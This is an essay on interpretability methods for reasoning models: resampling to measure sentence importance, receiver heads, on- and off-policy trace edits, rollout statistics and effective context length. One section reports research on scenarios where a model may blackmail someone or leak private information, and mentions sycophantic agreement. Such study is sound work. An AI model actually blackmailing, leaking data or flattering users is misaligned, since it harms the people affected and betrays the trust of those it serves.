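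To measure a sentence's importance, they generated 100 rollouts from the point just before it, where the model may write something else. They then computed the KL divergence between the final answers from these rollouts and those from 100 rollouts that kept the sentence. The model often writes nearly the same sentence again, so they counted only rollouts where the replacement had a different meaning. Rollouts that keep sentence 13 also serve as the rollouts from just before sentence 14, so each sentence needs only one new set of 100, which is still about 14,400 rollouts for an average trace.

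In one problem, the model has to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It first multiplies five digits by four and gets 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 needs only three binary digits. Accuracy across the rollouts declines from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model considers converting the number to decimal. Bogdan and colleagues print five alternatives to that sentence, two of which led to the correct answer, 19. Making the model answer immediately after sentence 13 hides its importance, because the model hasn't yet done the calculation. Across the 20 traces, sentences that make plans or express doubt generally mattered more than calculations and recalled facts.

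If half of a sentence's hundred rollouts reach the correct answer, the standard error of that proportion is 5 percentage points. The difference between two such sets has a standard error of 7 points, so a change of less than about 14 points may be due to chance. Bogdan and colleagues warn that the estimates become noisy when fewer than about ten replacements differ in meaning.

The thousands of rollouts measure answers and later sentences. The attention measurements come from the 20 original traces, two per problem.

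### How to find a receiver head

Bogdan and colleagues expected some heads to concentrate their attention on important sentences. For each head and trace, they averaged the attention weights between each pair of sentences. They calculated how much attention each sentence received from later ones, leaving out its nearest neighbours. They call a head a receiver head if it gives a few sentences much more of this attention than the rest.

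They identified these heads by kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. If one sentence out of ten has a high score and the other nine share a low one, the kurtosis is 8.1. If the two scores are split five and five, it is 1.

Kurtosis doesn't depend on how large the scores are. A head that gives one sentence a score of 0.011 and the others 0.010 has the same kurtosis as a head that gives one sentence 0.5 and the others 0.01, so a receiver head may give even its preferred sentences little attention. The largest possible kurtosis also grows with the number of sentences, reaching about 142 for a trace of 144 sentences, so long traces can dominate an average over traces.

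Bogdan and colleagues checked whether the same heads stand out on different problems by calculating each head's kurtosis separately on two halves of the problem set. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.67 across heads. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts the reliability of a full test from that of its halves, gives a reliability of about 0.80 for the average over all ten problems. This is good evidence that certain heads consistently narrow their attention on problems of this kind, but the sentences they focus on could still be unimportant.

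The 16 heads with the highest kurtosis also tended to select the same sentences, with an average correlation of 0.60 between two heads, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads. Much of the agreement therefore reflects something most heads share, possibly a sentence's position.

### What a correlation of 0.22 supports

Bogdan and colleagues compared attention with two other measures of a sentence's influence on later sentences. With resampling, they measured how much more or less often a later sentence appears when the earlier one is present. With attention suppression, they blocked all attention to a sentence, in every layer and head, and measured how much the next-token probabilities of each later sentence changed.

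| Comparison | Mean rank correlation | 95% interval | Traces with a positive correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head attention and resampling | 0.22 | 0.17–0.30 | 18 of 20 |
| Attention suppression and resampling | 0.20 | 0.12–0.27 | 19 of 20 |
| The same, for sentences fewer than five apart | 0.34 | 0.27–0.40 | – |
| Receiver-head attention and suppression | 0.19 | 0.10–0.28 | – |

The correlations are consistently positive, so they are unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak. At a rank correlation of 0.22, the two rankings share about 5% of their variance. If both scores are roughly normally distributed and we pick two random sentences from a trace, the one with more receiver-head attention has the larger resampling effect about 57% of the time. At a correlation of 0.34, this rises to about 62%.

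Bogdan and colleagues argue that the agreement between suppression and resampling is substantial given that resampling is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. Noise does lower correlations. For example, if the resampling scores had a reliability of 0.5 and the attention scores had no error, a measured correlation of 0.22 would correspond to a true one of 0.31. The second argument also has some force, since suppression is meant to measure a sentence's direct effect on a later one, while resampling includes effects that pass through the sentences in between. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) adds that suppression captures a change in token probabilities at the later sentence's position, which differs from its effect on the particular sentence the model wrote. But if the measures have different targets, a low correlation doesn't refute either,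 and a higher one wouldn't fully validate them.

A sentence's position in the trace could also produce a positive correlation. Dilution lowers the scores of late sentences, but being closer, on average, to the sentences that follow them raises those scores. If a sentence's resampling effect also depends on position, the two measures could correlate without any link between attention and influence. Bogdan and colleagues found no sign in exploratory checks that position invalidated their results, but calculating the correlation only among sentences at similar positions would be a more direct test. The 20 traces also come in pairs that share a problem, so they carry less information than traces from 20 different problems would.

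Receiver-head attention requires no additional rollouts, and these results support using it to choose sentences for further testing, but not to measure their importance. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) scores sentences by receiver-head attention and treats the highest-scoring ones as the thought anchors of a trace, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports.

### Text the model would write and text inserted by hand

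Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, object to explaining a reasoning model from a single trace. Sampling again could have produced different reasoning, so one trace can't show which steps generally cause an outcome. They consider a handful of random seeds insufficient too. They instead keep part of a trace, resample the rest many times and compare the results.

They call an edit to a trace on-policy if the model could plausibly have written the new sentence at that point, and off-policy otherwise. To make on-policy edits, they sampled many candidate sentences from the model at the chosen position and kept those with the intended meaning, such as doubt. Their off-policy sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different context.

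In two scenarios where a model could blackmail someone or expose private information, off-policy edits hardly changed the final decision. On-policy edits had larger effects, and some eliminated the behaviour. The table shows how often the model continued its previous reasoning after the inserted sentence.

| Inserted sentence | Blackmail | Whistleblowing | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 14.0% | 9.2% |
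| From another model | 26.1% | 25.7% | 24.2% |
| Same model, different context | 27.6% | 17.8% | 22.5% |
| Resampled in place | 11.4% | 7.1% | 32.3% |

The model ignored resampled sentences less often than handwritten edits in the two decision scenarios, but more often in mathematics. Macar and colleagues suggest that mathematical corrections depend less on context. Handwritten edits are therefore not always weaker, and a researcher has to check both types on the task being studied.

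Attention measured after an inserted sentence raises the same issue. The weights are correct for the edited text, but they are weak evidence about attention in the model's own rollouts if the model would almost never write that sentence there. Changing "blue" to "green" in the key prompt avoids the problem because the user writes the prompt.

Comparing two models on the same text can also mix the two kinds. Bogdan and colleagues gave the reasoning model's traces to the base version of Qwen-14B. The sentences with the highest scores got 1.8 times as much attention from the reasoning model's receiver heads as from the base model's. But the reasoning model had written those traces, which may account for some of the difference. The same comparison with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed no difference.

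Another difficulty is that the model often repeats a removed sentence's idea later. Macar and colleagues measure this resilience by resampling from the removed sentence onward and looking for a close match in the new text. If they find one, they resample from there, and they count the rounds until the idea stops returning. A stricter version of the importance measure uses only rollouts in which the idea never reappears. In the blackmail scenario, the simpler version gave similar values to all kinds of sentences, while the stricter one gave higher values to planning sentences.

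If an idea returns in 90 of 100 rollouts, the stricter measure uses only the other ten, and those may differ from the rest in other ways too. Because a deleted idea can return, researchers have to measure attention to it wherever it appears. A researcher who deletes a sentence and follows only its old position may conclude that the head has lost the information, when the head is attending to a restatement 30 sentences later.

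To study how a model evaluates résumés, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each version of a prompt, resampled once from each sentence, and grouped similar sentences across traces. This gives a poor estimate of a single sentence's effect in its trace, but a better estimate of the effect such sentences usually have. Claims about how a head usually attends also benefit more from many traces than from a close study of one.

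### When only correct answers enter the average

Averaging over many texts doesn't help if the texts are selected by outcome. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?*, studied where three reasoning models attend in their own traces as they write the final answer. They sampled at T = 0.65 and top-p = 0.95, mainly on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Their heatmaps, each averaged over 100 correct solutions, show a soft diagonal, with later answer tokens attending to later parts of the trace.

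Chen and colleagues take the diagonal as confirmation that structured reading is intrinsic to correct reasoning. Their averages show that the diagonal is common in correct solutions, but they present incorrect solutions only as individual examples. Without a matching average for incorrect solutions, they can't show that the diagonal distinguishes correct solutions from incorrect ones.

The human annotations of individual solutions generated by R1-Distill-Llama-8B are better evidence. Three annotators judged whether each solution had the structured pattern, and the table leaves out the three solutions they disagreed on.

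| Sample | Correct, with pattern | Correct, without | Incorrect, with pattern | Incorrect, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 random solutions | 159 | 12 | 3 | 23 |
| 50 correct and 50 incorrect | 48 | 2 | 4 | 46 |

In the random sample, 93% of correct solutions had the pattern, compared with 12% of incorrect ones. The association is strong, but the 12% comes from only 26 solutions and has a 95% interval of about 4% to 29%.

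The choice of sample also affects what a missing pattern implies. In the random sample, 34% of the solutions without the pattern were correct, compared with 4% in the balanced sample. Only the first figure estimates what happens when the model answers these problems normally, because the balanced sample overrepresents incorrect solutions.

Bogdan and colleagues' design has a similar effect. If the model solves a problem 25% of the time, the correct trace represents a quarter of its rollouts but makes up half the sample. Suppose a head gives a sentence 0.4 of its weight in correct traces and 0.2 in incorrect ones. Weighting the two equally gives an average of 0.30, but the expected average over the model's rollouts is 0.25. The design is sensible for comparing correct and incorrect traces, but an estimate of usual behaviour would need to weight each kind by how often the model produces it.

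Traces with different outcomes can also differ in structure. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found at least one highly important sentence in 87% of the traces where the model wrongly agreed with the user, but in only 13% of the correct traces. Someone who studied only correct traces would conclude that such sentences are rare.

### Averaging across rollouts

Before sampling, a researcher should choose the head, the token whose weight matters, the rows to measure and the sampling settings. The sample should include every rollout, whatever its answer. If the researcher excludes any, they should state how many and why.

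Rollouts differ in length, so row 200 may belong to a plan in one and to the final answer in another. Researchers can align them by event instead. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models to count records scattered through passages of about 10,000 tokens. As a model listed the records in its trace, they measured each head's attention to the next record just before the model named it. The third item in one list then lines up with the third item in another, wherever each occurs. They also reported that 15 of 20 random seeds for Qwen3-8B and 19 of 20 for Gemma-4-E4B contributed usable list items.

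Chen and colleagues align by relative position instead, rescaling every trace and answer to run from 0 to 1. This suits a claim about gradual drift, but the midpoint of one trace may be part of a plan and the midpoint of another part of a check. Averaging can also produce a pattern that no single rollout has. If each rollout has one dark cell at a different place on the diagonal, the averaged heatmap shows a continuous band. They also summarize each row by the average position of its attention, which has the same weakness. A token that puts half its attention on the start of the trace and half on the end gets a value of 0.5, even though it ignores the middle.

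The next step is to average within each rollout and only then across rollouts, as Shan and colleagues do with their seeds. Suppose a model reasons about the spare key before answering, and we measure one head's weight on "blue" in the prompt each time the model is about to name the colour. Here are invented results from eight rollouts:

| Rollout | Rows measured | Average weight on "blue" |
|---|---|---|
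| 1 | 2 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 12 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.58 |
| 7 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.50 |

The average of the eight rollout averages is 0.50, which describes a typical rollout. Pooling all 40 rows gives 0.37, because rollouts 4 and 7 mention the colour so often. This average is also valid, but it describes a typical mention.

With $\bar a_r$ as the average in rollout *r*, $\bar a$ as their mean and *R* as the number of rollouts, the standard error of the mean is

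$$\mathrm{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{R}}, \qquad s^2 = \frac{1}{R-1} \sum_{r=1}^{R} (\bar a_r - \bar a)^2$$

The squared deviations add up to 0.2688, so *s* is $\sqrt{0.2688/7}$ = 0.196 and the standard error is 0.196/√8 = 0.069. With only eight rollouts, the 95% interval extends 2.36 standard errors on each side, from 0.34 to 0.66.

If all the rows in a rollout have the same weight, treating the 40 rows as independent gives a much smaller standard error, 0.031 around 0.37, and an interval from 0.31 to 0.43. This understates the error, because the sample contains only eight independent draws. Treating each rollout as a unit gives a standard error of 0.084, even for the average over mentions.

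The standard deviation *s* belongs in the report too, because it describes how much rollouts differ, and more sampling doesn't shrink it. Plotting the eight values is better still. Six lie between 0.50 and 0.70 and two near 0.20, so the model may have two ways of answering, and the mean of 0.50 describes neither group well. In the two low rollouts, the head may be attending to earlier mentions of the colour in the trace instead of to the prompt. A reader could check this.

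A 95% interval of ±*h* needs roughly $(1.96\,s/h)^2$ rollouts, or about 60 for ±0.05 and 370 for ±0.02. But eight rollouts give only a rough estimate of *s*. The true value could plausibly lie between 0.13 and 0.40, so ±0.05 could need anywhere from 26 to about 245 rollouts. It makes sense to recalculate *s* and the number needed after the first few dozen rollouts.

For a claim about many prompts, the prompt becomes the unit. With *P* prompts and *R* rollouts of each,

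$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_P^2}{P} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{PR}}$$

where $\sigma_P$ is the standard deviation between prompts and $\sigma_R$ the one between rollouts of the same prompt. If both are 0.2, a thousand rollouts give a standard error of 0.064 when they come from 10 prompts and 0.021 when they come from 100. More rollouts of the same ten prompts can't reduce it below 0.063.

Bogdan and colleagues followed this rule when they tested whether receiver heads matter for accuracy. They ran 32 problems 16 times each, and their significance test compared averages for the 32 problems instead of treating all 512 rollouts as independent. Disabling 512 receiver heads lowered accuracy from 64% to 28%, while disabling 512 other heads in the same layers lowered it to 37%. They counted unfinished rollouts as wrong, but found a similar difference when they excluded them.

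Choosing a head and measuring it on the same rollouts exaggerates the result. If all 1,920 heads had the same true average and independent errors of 0.069, the highest measured average would still be about 0.24 too high by chance. Errors in real heads are correlated, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Shan and colleagues avoid this bias in their ablation tests by choosing heads on one set of seeds and testing them on another.

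## How far a model attends and how much context it uses

Several different numbers can be taken for a model's context length. Mistral 7B, an open model, has 32 layers, each with a 4,096-token attention window. Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2023) list its context length in *Mistral 7B* as 8,192 tokens and its "theoretical attention span" as about 131,000. Neither number measures how far back a change in the text would still alter the model's next word.

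| Quantity | Meaning | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Most tokens the model accepts | Documentation and server settings |
| Reach | Greatest distance information can travel through the layers | Attention masks and number of layers |
| Attention distance | How far back a head's weight lies | Attention patterns |
| Dependence distance | How far back a change in the text still changes the prediction | Experiments with edited text |

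Dependence distance can't exceed reach, but the four quantities are otherwise only loosely related. A head can put most of its weight on a distant sink that contributes nothing, so a large attention distance doesn't imply that the model depends on distant tokens. A model can also depend on distant tokens when every head attends only to nearby ones, because the nearby tokens may hold information from further back.

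The context window is the easiest of the four to look up but the least informative about how much context a model uses. In *You don't need long context*, Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) list windows from 200,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 to 1.05 million for GPT 5.6 Sol. They report that leading models lose little or no accuracy on a broad range of long tasks when software regularly condenses the history to keep the context short, typically 16,000 to 50,000 tokens.

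### The reach of stacked windows

One layer with a window of *W* tokens can move information forward by at most *W* − 1 positions. The next layer can move it the same distance again. After *L* layers, the reach is

$$R_L = L(W - 1)$$

For Mistral 7B this is 32 × 4,095, or 131,040 tokens. Jiang and colleagues multiply by *W* instead, which gives 131,072.

With a 16-token window, the final "the" in the key prompt cannot attend directly to "blue", 18 tokens earlier, but two such layers have a reach of 30 tokens. In the first layer, the second "key", at position 26, can attend to "blue". In the second layer, the final "the" can attend to that "key" and get the colour from it. The second layer's heatmap would show a dark cell under "key" and a blank one under "blue".

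The formula applies only when every layer has a window. Gemma 4 31B accepts 256,000 tokens, but its 50 local layers alone reach 51,150. It reaches the rest through its global layers.

Papers use different names for the number of layers times the window size. *Sliding-window beats linear attention* (2026) calls it the "effective receptive field". *Block-Recurrent Transformers* (2022) calls it the "theoretical receptive field", because a model may struggle to learn to use that much context, and reserves "effective" for the context the model uses in practice. A reader who meets either term therefore has to check whether the number was calculated or measured.

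### Why the usable reach is shorter

MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* gives two reasons: attention dilutes information at each step, and the residual connections make distant influence decay exponentially. To estimate the effect roughly, suppose each layer of a model with Mistral's dimensions keeps 90% of a position's vector and takes 10% from attention, spread evenly over the window. Over 32 layers, information then makes 3.2 jumps on average, each covering about half a window, so it typically travels about 6,600 tokens. Information from more than halfway to the theoretical limit of 32 windows would need at least 17 jumps, and all routes with that many jumps together carry less than two billionths of the total.

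The lab makes the stronger claim that usable reach is proportional to the window size regardless of depth. In this calculation, doubling the layers doubles the average distance, so the lab's claim needs a further assumption, for example that attention's share shrinks in later layers. Trained heads also don't have to spread their weight evenly. A head that puts nearly all its weight on one token can pass information on with little dilution, so the calculation describes a default that training may overcome.

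*Block-Recurrent Transformers* points out that the earlier Transformer-XL reuses cached keys and values from the previous segment, but the training signal can't flow back into them. The model therefore gets little direct training in storing information there for later use. *Short window attention enables long-term memorization* (2025) studied models that combine sliding windows with linear attention, and found that shorter windows improved retrieval beyond the training length, although they reduce the reach of the sliding-window layers.

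In *Thinking Outside the Box*, DeLise and Cromelin (2026) directly tested whether a model can still use information from a token after that token's entry has been deleted from the cache. They gave five models a 512-token cache and deleted the oldest entry at each step. The prompt stated a secret code, continued with filler, and then asked the model to pick the code from four candidates, so guessing would score 25%. For comparison, they ran each model on the last 512 tokens alone, with all keys and values recomputed.

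All five models scored 100% when they could still attend to the code in their last step. One token later, when they no longer could, accuracy was 32% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 47% for Qwen2.5-3B, 82% for Llama 3.1 8B, 97% for Mistral 7B and 100% for Muse Glimmer 30B. The code had left the cache, so later entries must have contained the information.

A harder version began with a statement that the code would follow a certain marker, then had filler, then the marker and the code. With at least 512 tokens of filler between the statement and the code, and the code 32 to 256 tokens outside the final window, Muse Glimmer averaged 63% and Mistral 40%. The other three models were close to chance. In theory, Mistral's 32 layers with this cache could reach back roughly 16,000 tokens, but the code was never more than about 770 tokens from the end, less than 5% of that distance.

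Deleting the first tokens also removes the usual attention sink, which can disrupt a model. That probably doesn't explain the failures, because all five models scored 100% with the sink already gone. Mistral and Muse Glimmer have sliding-window layers in their published designs, which may be why they did better, but DeLise and Cromelin caution that the models differ in many other ways. Even when a model answers wrongly, the cache may still hold the information in a form the model can't use for this question.

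### Mean attention distance

The usual summary of where a row's weight lies is its mean attention distance:

$$D_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\,(i - j)$$

A single attention sink can make the mean attention distance meaningless. Suppose a head at position 1,000 gives half its weight to the first token and spreads the other half evenly over itself and the nine tokens before it. The sink is 999 tokens away and the other tokens are 4.5 away on average, so the mean is about 502, although no weight lies near that distance. At position 10,000, the same behaviour gives a mean of about 5,002. Excluding the sink and rescaling the remaining weights gives a mean of 4.5 at both positions.

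Position encodings can distort the mean in the other direction. ALiBi, for example, subtracts a penalty proportional to distance from each attention score. If the penalty is 0.1 per token and all tokens otherwise score the same, the mean distance in a long row is about 9.5, whatever the text contains. A token 1,000 positions back would need a score 100 higher than the current token's, before the penalty, to get the same weight. *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via the Lens of Receptive Field Analysis* (2022) accordingly treats ALiBi as a kind of attention window.

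A bias towards recent tokens can also arise without a penalty. In *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026), the recency bias in a 350-million-parameter model's vectors grew smoothly from one sliding-window layer to the next. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) separated the effect of position from that of vocabulary by sliding a ten-word window along each text, so that every word it scored appeared once in every position. The most recent positions mattered most, and this bias strengthened in deeper layers. Early layers also favoured the start of the window.

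A short attention distance in a deep layer is weak evidence that the model doesn't use distant text. *Near-Oracle KV Selection via Pre-hoc Sparsity for Long-Context Inference* (2026) argues that very early tokens, apart from sinks, receive negligible attention from later ones, and that lower layers have already carried their content forward. If so, deep layers can use the beginning of a document while attending only to its end.

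The share of attention weight beyond a few fixed distances is more useful for comparing heads than the mean attention distance, with attention sinks counted separately. For a model with a position penalty, a sensible baseline is the set of weights that the penalty alone would produce.

### Attention by distance in small models

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya measured how attention declines with distance, from 5 to 100 tokens. They sampled positions in Wikipedia texts of up to 512 tokens and measured the attention weight on the token exactly *d* positions back, averaged over all layers and heads. The table shows how far this average fell from its value at *d* = 5.

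| Distance | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 45% | 38% |
| 20 | 76% | 67% | 58% |
| 50 | 90% | 85% | 79% |
| 80 | 92% | 90% | 82% |
| 95 | 91% | 87% | 81% |

All three curves fall steeply at first and then level off. GPT-2, which has the fewest layers, has the steepest curve, and OPT-1.3B, which has the most, has the gentlest.

Attention appeared to jump at a distance of exactly 100 tokens. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, it was 3.7 times its value at 5 tokens and about 29 times its value at 95. The attention sink caused the jump, because some of the pairs sampled at this distance ended on the first token. If one sampled row in ten did so and gave that token 0.4 of its weight, this would add 0.04 to the average, about the size of the jump. Someone who measured only at 5, 50 and 100 tokens might have reported that attention recovers at long range. Dangal and Shakya excluded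 the 100-token distance from their analysis.

To test whether more attention would help, they then added a constant to the attention scores of all articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they suspected of relaying context. With a constant of 2, attention to these tokens rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant benefit, and LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse. OPT-1.3B improved by 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens but lost 0.3 points at 40 to 90 tokens.

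The measured rise of only 24% is surprisingly small, because adding 2 to a score multiplies a token's weight by 7.4 relative to tokens without the bonus. Within one row, the favoured tokens would need to have held over three quarters of the weight already for the rise to be that small, unless changes in other layers offset the bonus. Dangal and Shakya checked the redistribution only at a distance of 5, so the lack of benefit at 40 to 90 tokens may mean that little attention moved there. The LLaMA runs used only two random seeds each.

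Their last experiment tested retrieval. Each prompt stated four facts about invented names, and a model succeeded if it ranked the right name above the other three. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

| Distance | GPT-2 | LLaMA-3.2-1B | OPT-1.3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 35.5% | 36.0% |
| 50 | 15.5% | 44.0% | 67.0% |
| 80 | 10.0% | 58.5% | 84.0% |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that the rate of decay doesn't predict retrieval, and that the gap between LLaMA and OPT is the opposite of what decay would predict. Their figures don't support either claim. OPT has the gentlest decay and the best retrieval, and GPT-2 has the steepest decay and the worst retrieval, so the two rankings agree. But three models that differ in size and training can't establish whether decay predicts retrieval.

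The better evidence against a simple link comes from comparing distances within each model. As the distance grew from 10 to 80 tokens, OPT's average attention fell by 70% while its retrieval more than doubled. But greater distances also put more filler between the facts, which may have made them easier to tell apart. None of the models has more than 3.2 billion parameters, and averaging over all heads could hide a few that do the retrieving. The study is good evidence that an average attention curve can mislead, but it provides little evidence about contexts of thousands of tokens.

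### Measuring use by cutting and shuffling the text

Researchers can also leave attention aside and test how much worse a model predicts when it loses part of its context. Let *L*(*n*) be its average prediction loss when it sees only the last *n* tokens. The cost of the missing text is

$$\Delta(n) = L(n) - L(\text{full context})$$

The effective context is then the smallest *n* at which Δ(*n*) falls below a chosen threshold. If Δ is 0.08 at 100 tokens, 0.01 at 200 and 0.004 at 400, a threshold of 0.02 gives at most 200 tokens, while a threshold of 0.005 gives between 200 and 400.

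Khandelwal and colleagues made this approach well known with *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* (2018), which studied LSTMs, the recurrent networks that were common before transformers. They found an effective context of about 200 tokens. They also shuffled words at various distances and found that local word order mattered mainly within the last 20 tokens. Further back, replacing words still hurt predictions but reordering them did not, so the model seemed to keep a rough record of which words had occurred.

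Comparing models this way may understate how much context a model uses if it already predicts well from a short context, because it has less to gain from a longer one. Dai and colleagues, who introduced Transformer-XL in 2019, therefore defined relative effective context length for a group of models, measuring each gain against the best short-context model in the group. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) repeats their finding that Transformer-XL's dependencies were 80% longer than those of recurrent networks and 450% longer than those of standard transformers. By these figures, standard transformers of the time used only about a third as much context as recurrent networks.

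*What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) applied the shuffling tests to transformers and found that word order mattered even far from the predicted word, unlike in the LSTMs. Shuffling all words removed 41% of the usable information in mid-range context and 84% in long-range context. When the shuffle kept groups of three words together, the losses were 31% and 50%. Each percentage is a share of the usable information in that range, so the higher losses for distant text don't mean that it matters more overall.

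Average loss can also hide rare but important uses of distant text. If one token in 1,000 depends on something 50,000 tokens back, and seeing it lowers that token's loss by 5, the average falls by only 0.005. *Block-Recurrent Transformers* describes accurate predictions across more than 60,000 tokens, which could easily have little effect on average loss.

### Finding the right passage and still answering wrongly

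When accuracy falls in a longer context, the model may have failed to find the relevant passage or to use it. Gollapudi and colleagues separated these two failures in BlockSearch, the small document-search model mentioned earlier, which answers a query by writing the four-digit code of the matching document. They trained it with 256 documents in context and tested it with up to 10,000, or about a million tokens.

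Just before the model wrote the first digit, the researchers checked whether any of the 16 heads in layer 19 gave its highest attention score to a token in the correct document. They also measured the length of the vector that this document contributed to the layer's attention output, relative to the length of the whole output. The table gives results for MS MARCO, a set of web search queries. The last column is for a conventional search system, built from the same base model, that encodes each document separately.

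| Documents | Model writes the correct code | Some head ranks the document first | Relative contribution | Conventional search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 95.8% | 98% | 0.91 | 95.5% |
| 2,500 | 43.8% | 51% | 0.19 | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 18.8% | 33% | 0.06 | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 8% | 0.01 | 20.2% |

With 5,000 documents, at least one attention head located the correct document in 33% of queries, but the model gave that document's code in only 18.8%. So in at least 14% of queries, a head located the document and the model still gave the wrong code. Between 500 and 10,000 documents, the length of the layer's output vector fell by only about 36%, while its content shifted from the correct document to the others.

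The single-head measure is generous, because the model has no way to identify which of the 16 heads is right. With the scores of all heads added up, the correct document came first in 98% of queries with 500 documents, 6% with 5,000 and none with 10,000. One of the paper's tables puts the single-head figure near 100% for every collection size, which contradicts the paper's text and its conclusion that this signal weakens. The figures above come from the text.

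Dilution can't account for the whole decline. Conventional search doesn't spread attention over the collection, yet its accuracy also fell, to 20.2%, because a larger collection contains more documents that nearly fit. The experiments support dilution as the explanation for the remaining 20-point gap between the model and conventional search at 10,000 documents. The logarithmic score scaling mentioned earlier raised the model's accuracy from 0.2% to about 17%. Restricting attention to the 256 highest-scoring documents from layer 17 onwards raised it to 18.8%, and combining the two gave about 20%.

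With scaled scores, the correct document's share of the attention in layer 19 rose from 0.18% to only 1.9%. Both values would look blank on most heatmaps, but the increase accompanied a large gain in accuracy.

On LIMIT, a test that depends more on matching words than on general meaning, the combined version found a correct document for 13.5% of queries in the largest collection, compared with 2.9% for conventional search. The combined version's accuracy was still falling as the collection grew.

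The analysis covers two small models trained only for search, and their task, naming a document, is simpler than reasoning about its contents. But Gemini-3-flash, a much larger commercial model not trained on the task, had similar trouble. Its score fell from 95.0% with 500 documents to 16.2% with 10,000. Its attention patterns aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether its heads attended to the documents it failed to name.

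## Measuring and reporting effective context length

Gemini-3-flash's falling scores in the document search don't by themselves give it an effective context length. Someone first has to choose a bar, the lowest score that still counts as adequate. If *M*(*n*) is a model's score on one task at context length *n*, and τ is the bar, the effective context length is

$$L_\tau = \max\{\,n : M(m) \ge \tau \text{ for every tested length } m \le n\,\}$$

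Measuring an effective context length requires such a choice, unlike measuring attention distances or prediction losses. The choice often affects the result more than the model does.

### RULER's tasks and its bar

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models on 13 synthetic tasks at six lengths from 4K to 128K tokens. Nearly every model passed the usual test at the time, the needle in a haystack, in which a model must retrieve one sentence hidden in a long irrelevant text.

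Eight of the 13 tasks are harder or easier versions of that test. The needle assigns a value, such as a "magic number", to a key, and the model has to return the value. Some versions add similar needles as distractors, and others require several values. In variable tracking, lines such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 are scattered through the text, and the model has to name every variable that equals 12345. In two aggregation tasks, the model has to find the most frequent words in a long list. The last two tasks use questions from existing datasets and hide the paragraph with the answer among others from the same dataset.

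Hsieh and colleagues generated 500 examples for each task at each length and averaged the 13 task scores. They set the threshold at 85.6%, the score of Llama2-7B, an older chat model, at 4K tokens. A model's effective length is the longest tested length at which its average score exceeds that threshold.

| Model | Claimed window | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Effective length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
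| GPT-4 | 128K | 96.6 | 93.2 | 87.0 | 81.2 | 64K |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128K | 95.5 | 87.4 | 84.7 | 77.0 | 32K |
| LWM-7B | 1M | 82.3 | 69.1 | 68.1 | 65.0 | Below 4K |

Newer models have replaced all three, but the rule is still in use. Llama 3.1 8B scores 0.9 points below the threshold at 64K. If each answer is marked either right or wrong, the standard error of the difference between that score and Llama2-7B's is about half a point, so testing on a new set of examples might double the model's reported effective context length.

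The average also hides large differences between tasks. Hsieh and colleagues rate each category separately, using Llama2-7B's score in that category as the threshold. By this measure, Llama 3.1 8B has an effective length of 64K for retrieval and for variable tracking, 8K for aggregation and 128K for question answering. Retrieval supplies eight of the 13 scores, so it has 62% of the weight in the average.

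### What the bar decides

On question answering, the threshold is low because Llama2-7B, whose score sets it, reaches only 49.7%. LWM-7B falls from 61.2% at 4K to 52.6% at 128K but stays above the threshold, so its effective length on this task is rated at more than 128K, even though its overall rating is below 4K.

The NoLiMa benchmark instead sets each model's threshold as a fraction of that model's short-context score. The next table applies a relative threshold of 85% to RULER's question-answering scores.

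| Model | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K | 64K | 128K | Longest pass, bar of 49.7 | Longest pass, 85% of own 4K score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 76.0 | 68.0 | 61.6 | 59.0 | 128K | 32K |
| LWM-7B | 61.2 | 57.8 | 56.7 | 55.4 | 54.7 | 52.6 | 128K | 128K |

GPT-4 outperforms LWM-7B at every length, yet its effective length is only a quarter of LWM-7B's under the relative threshold. A relative threshold measures how much of its 4K performance a model keeps as the text grows, and a model that performs worse at 4K has less to lose. A fixed threshold based on what the job requires is usually better for choosing a model, while a relative threshold is more useful for studying how length affects one.

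Suppose a model scores 96, 93, 88, 83, 70 and 55% at the six lengths from 4K to 128K.

| Bar | Score required | Longest pass | First fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| RULER's overall bar | 85.6% | 16K | 32K |
| 85% of the 4K score | 81.6% | 32K | 64K |
| Half the 4K score | 48% | 128K | None |

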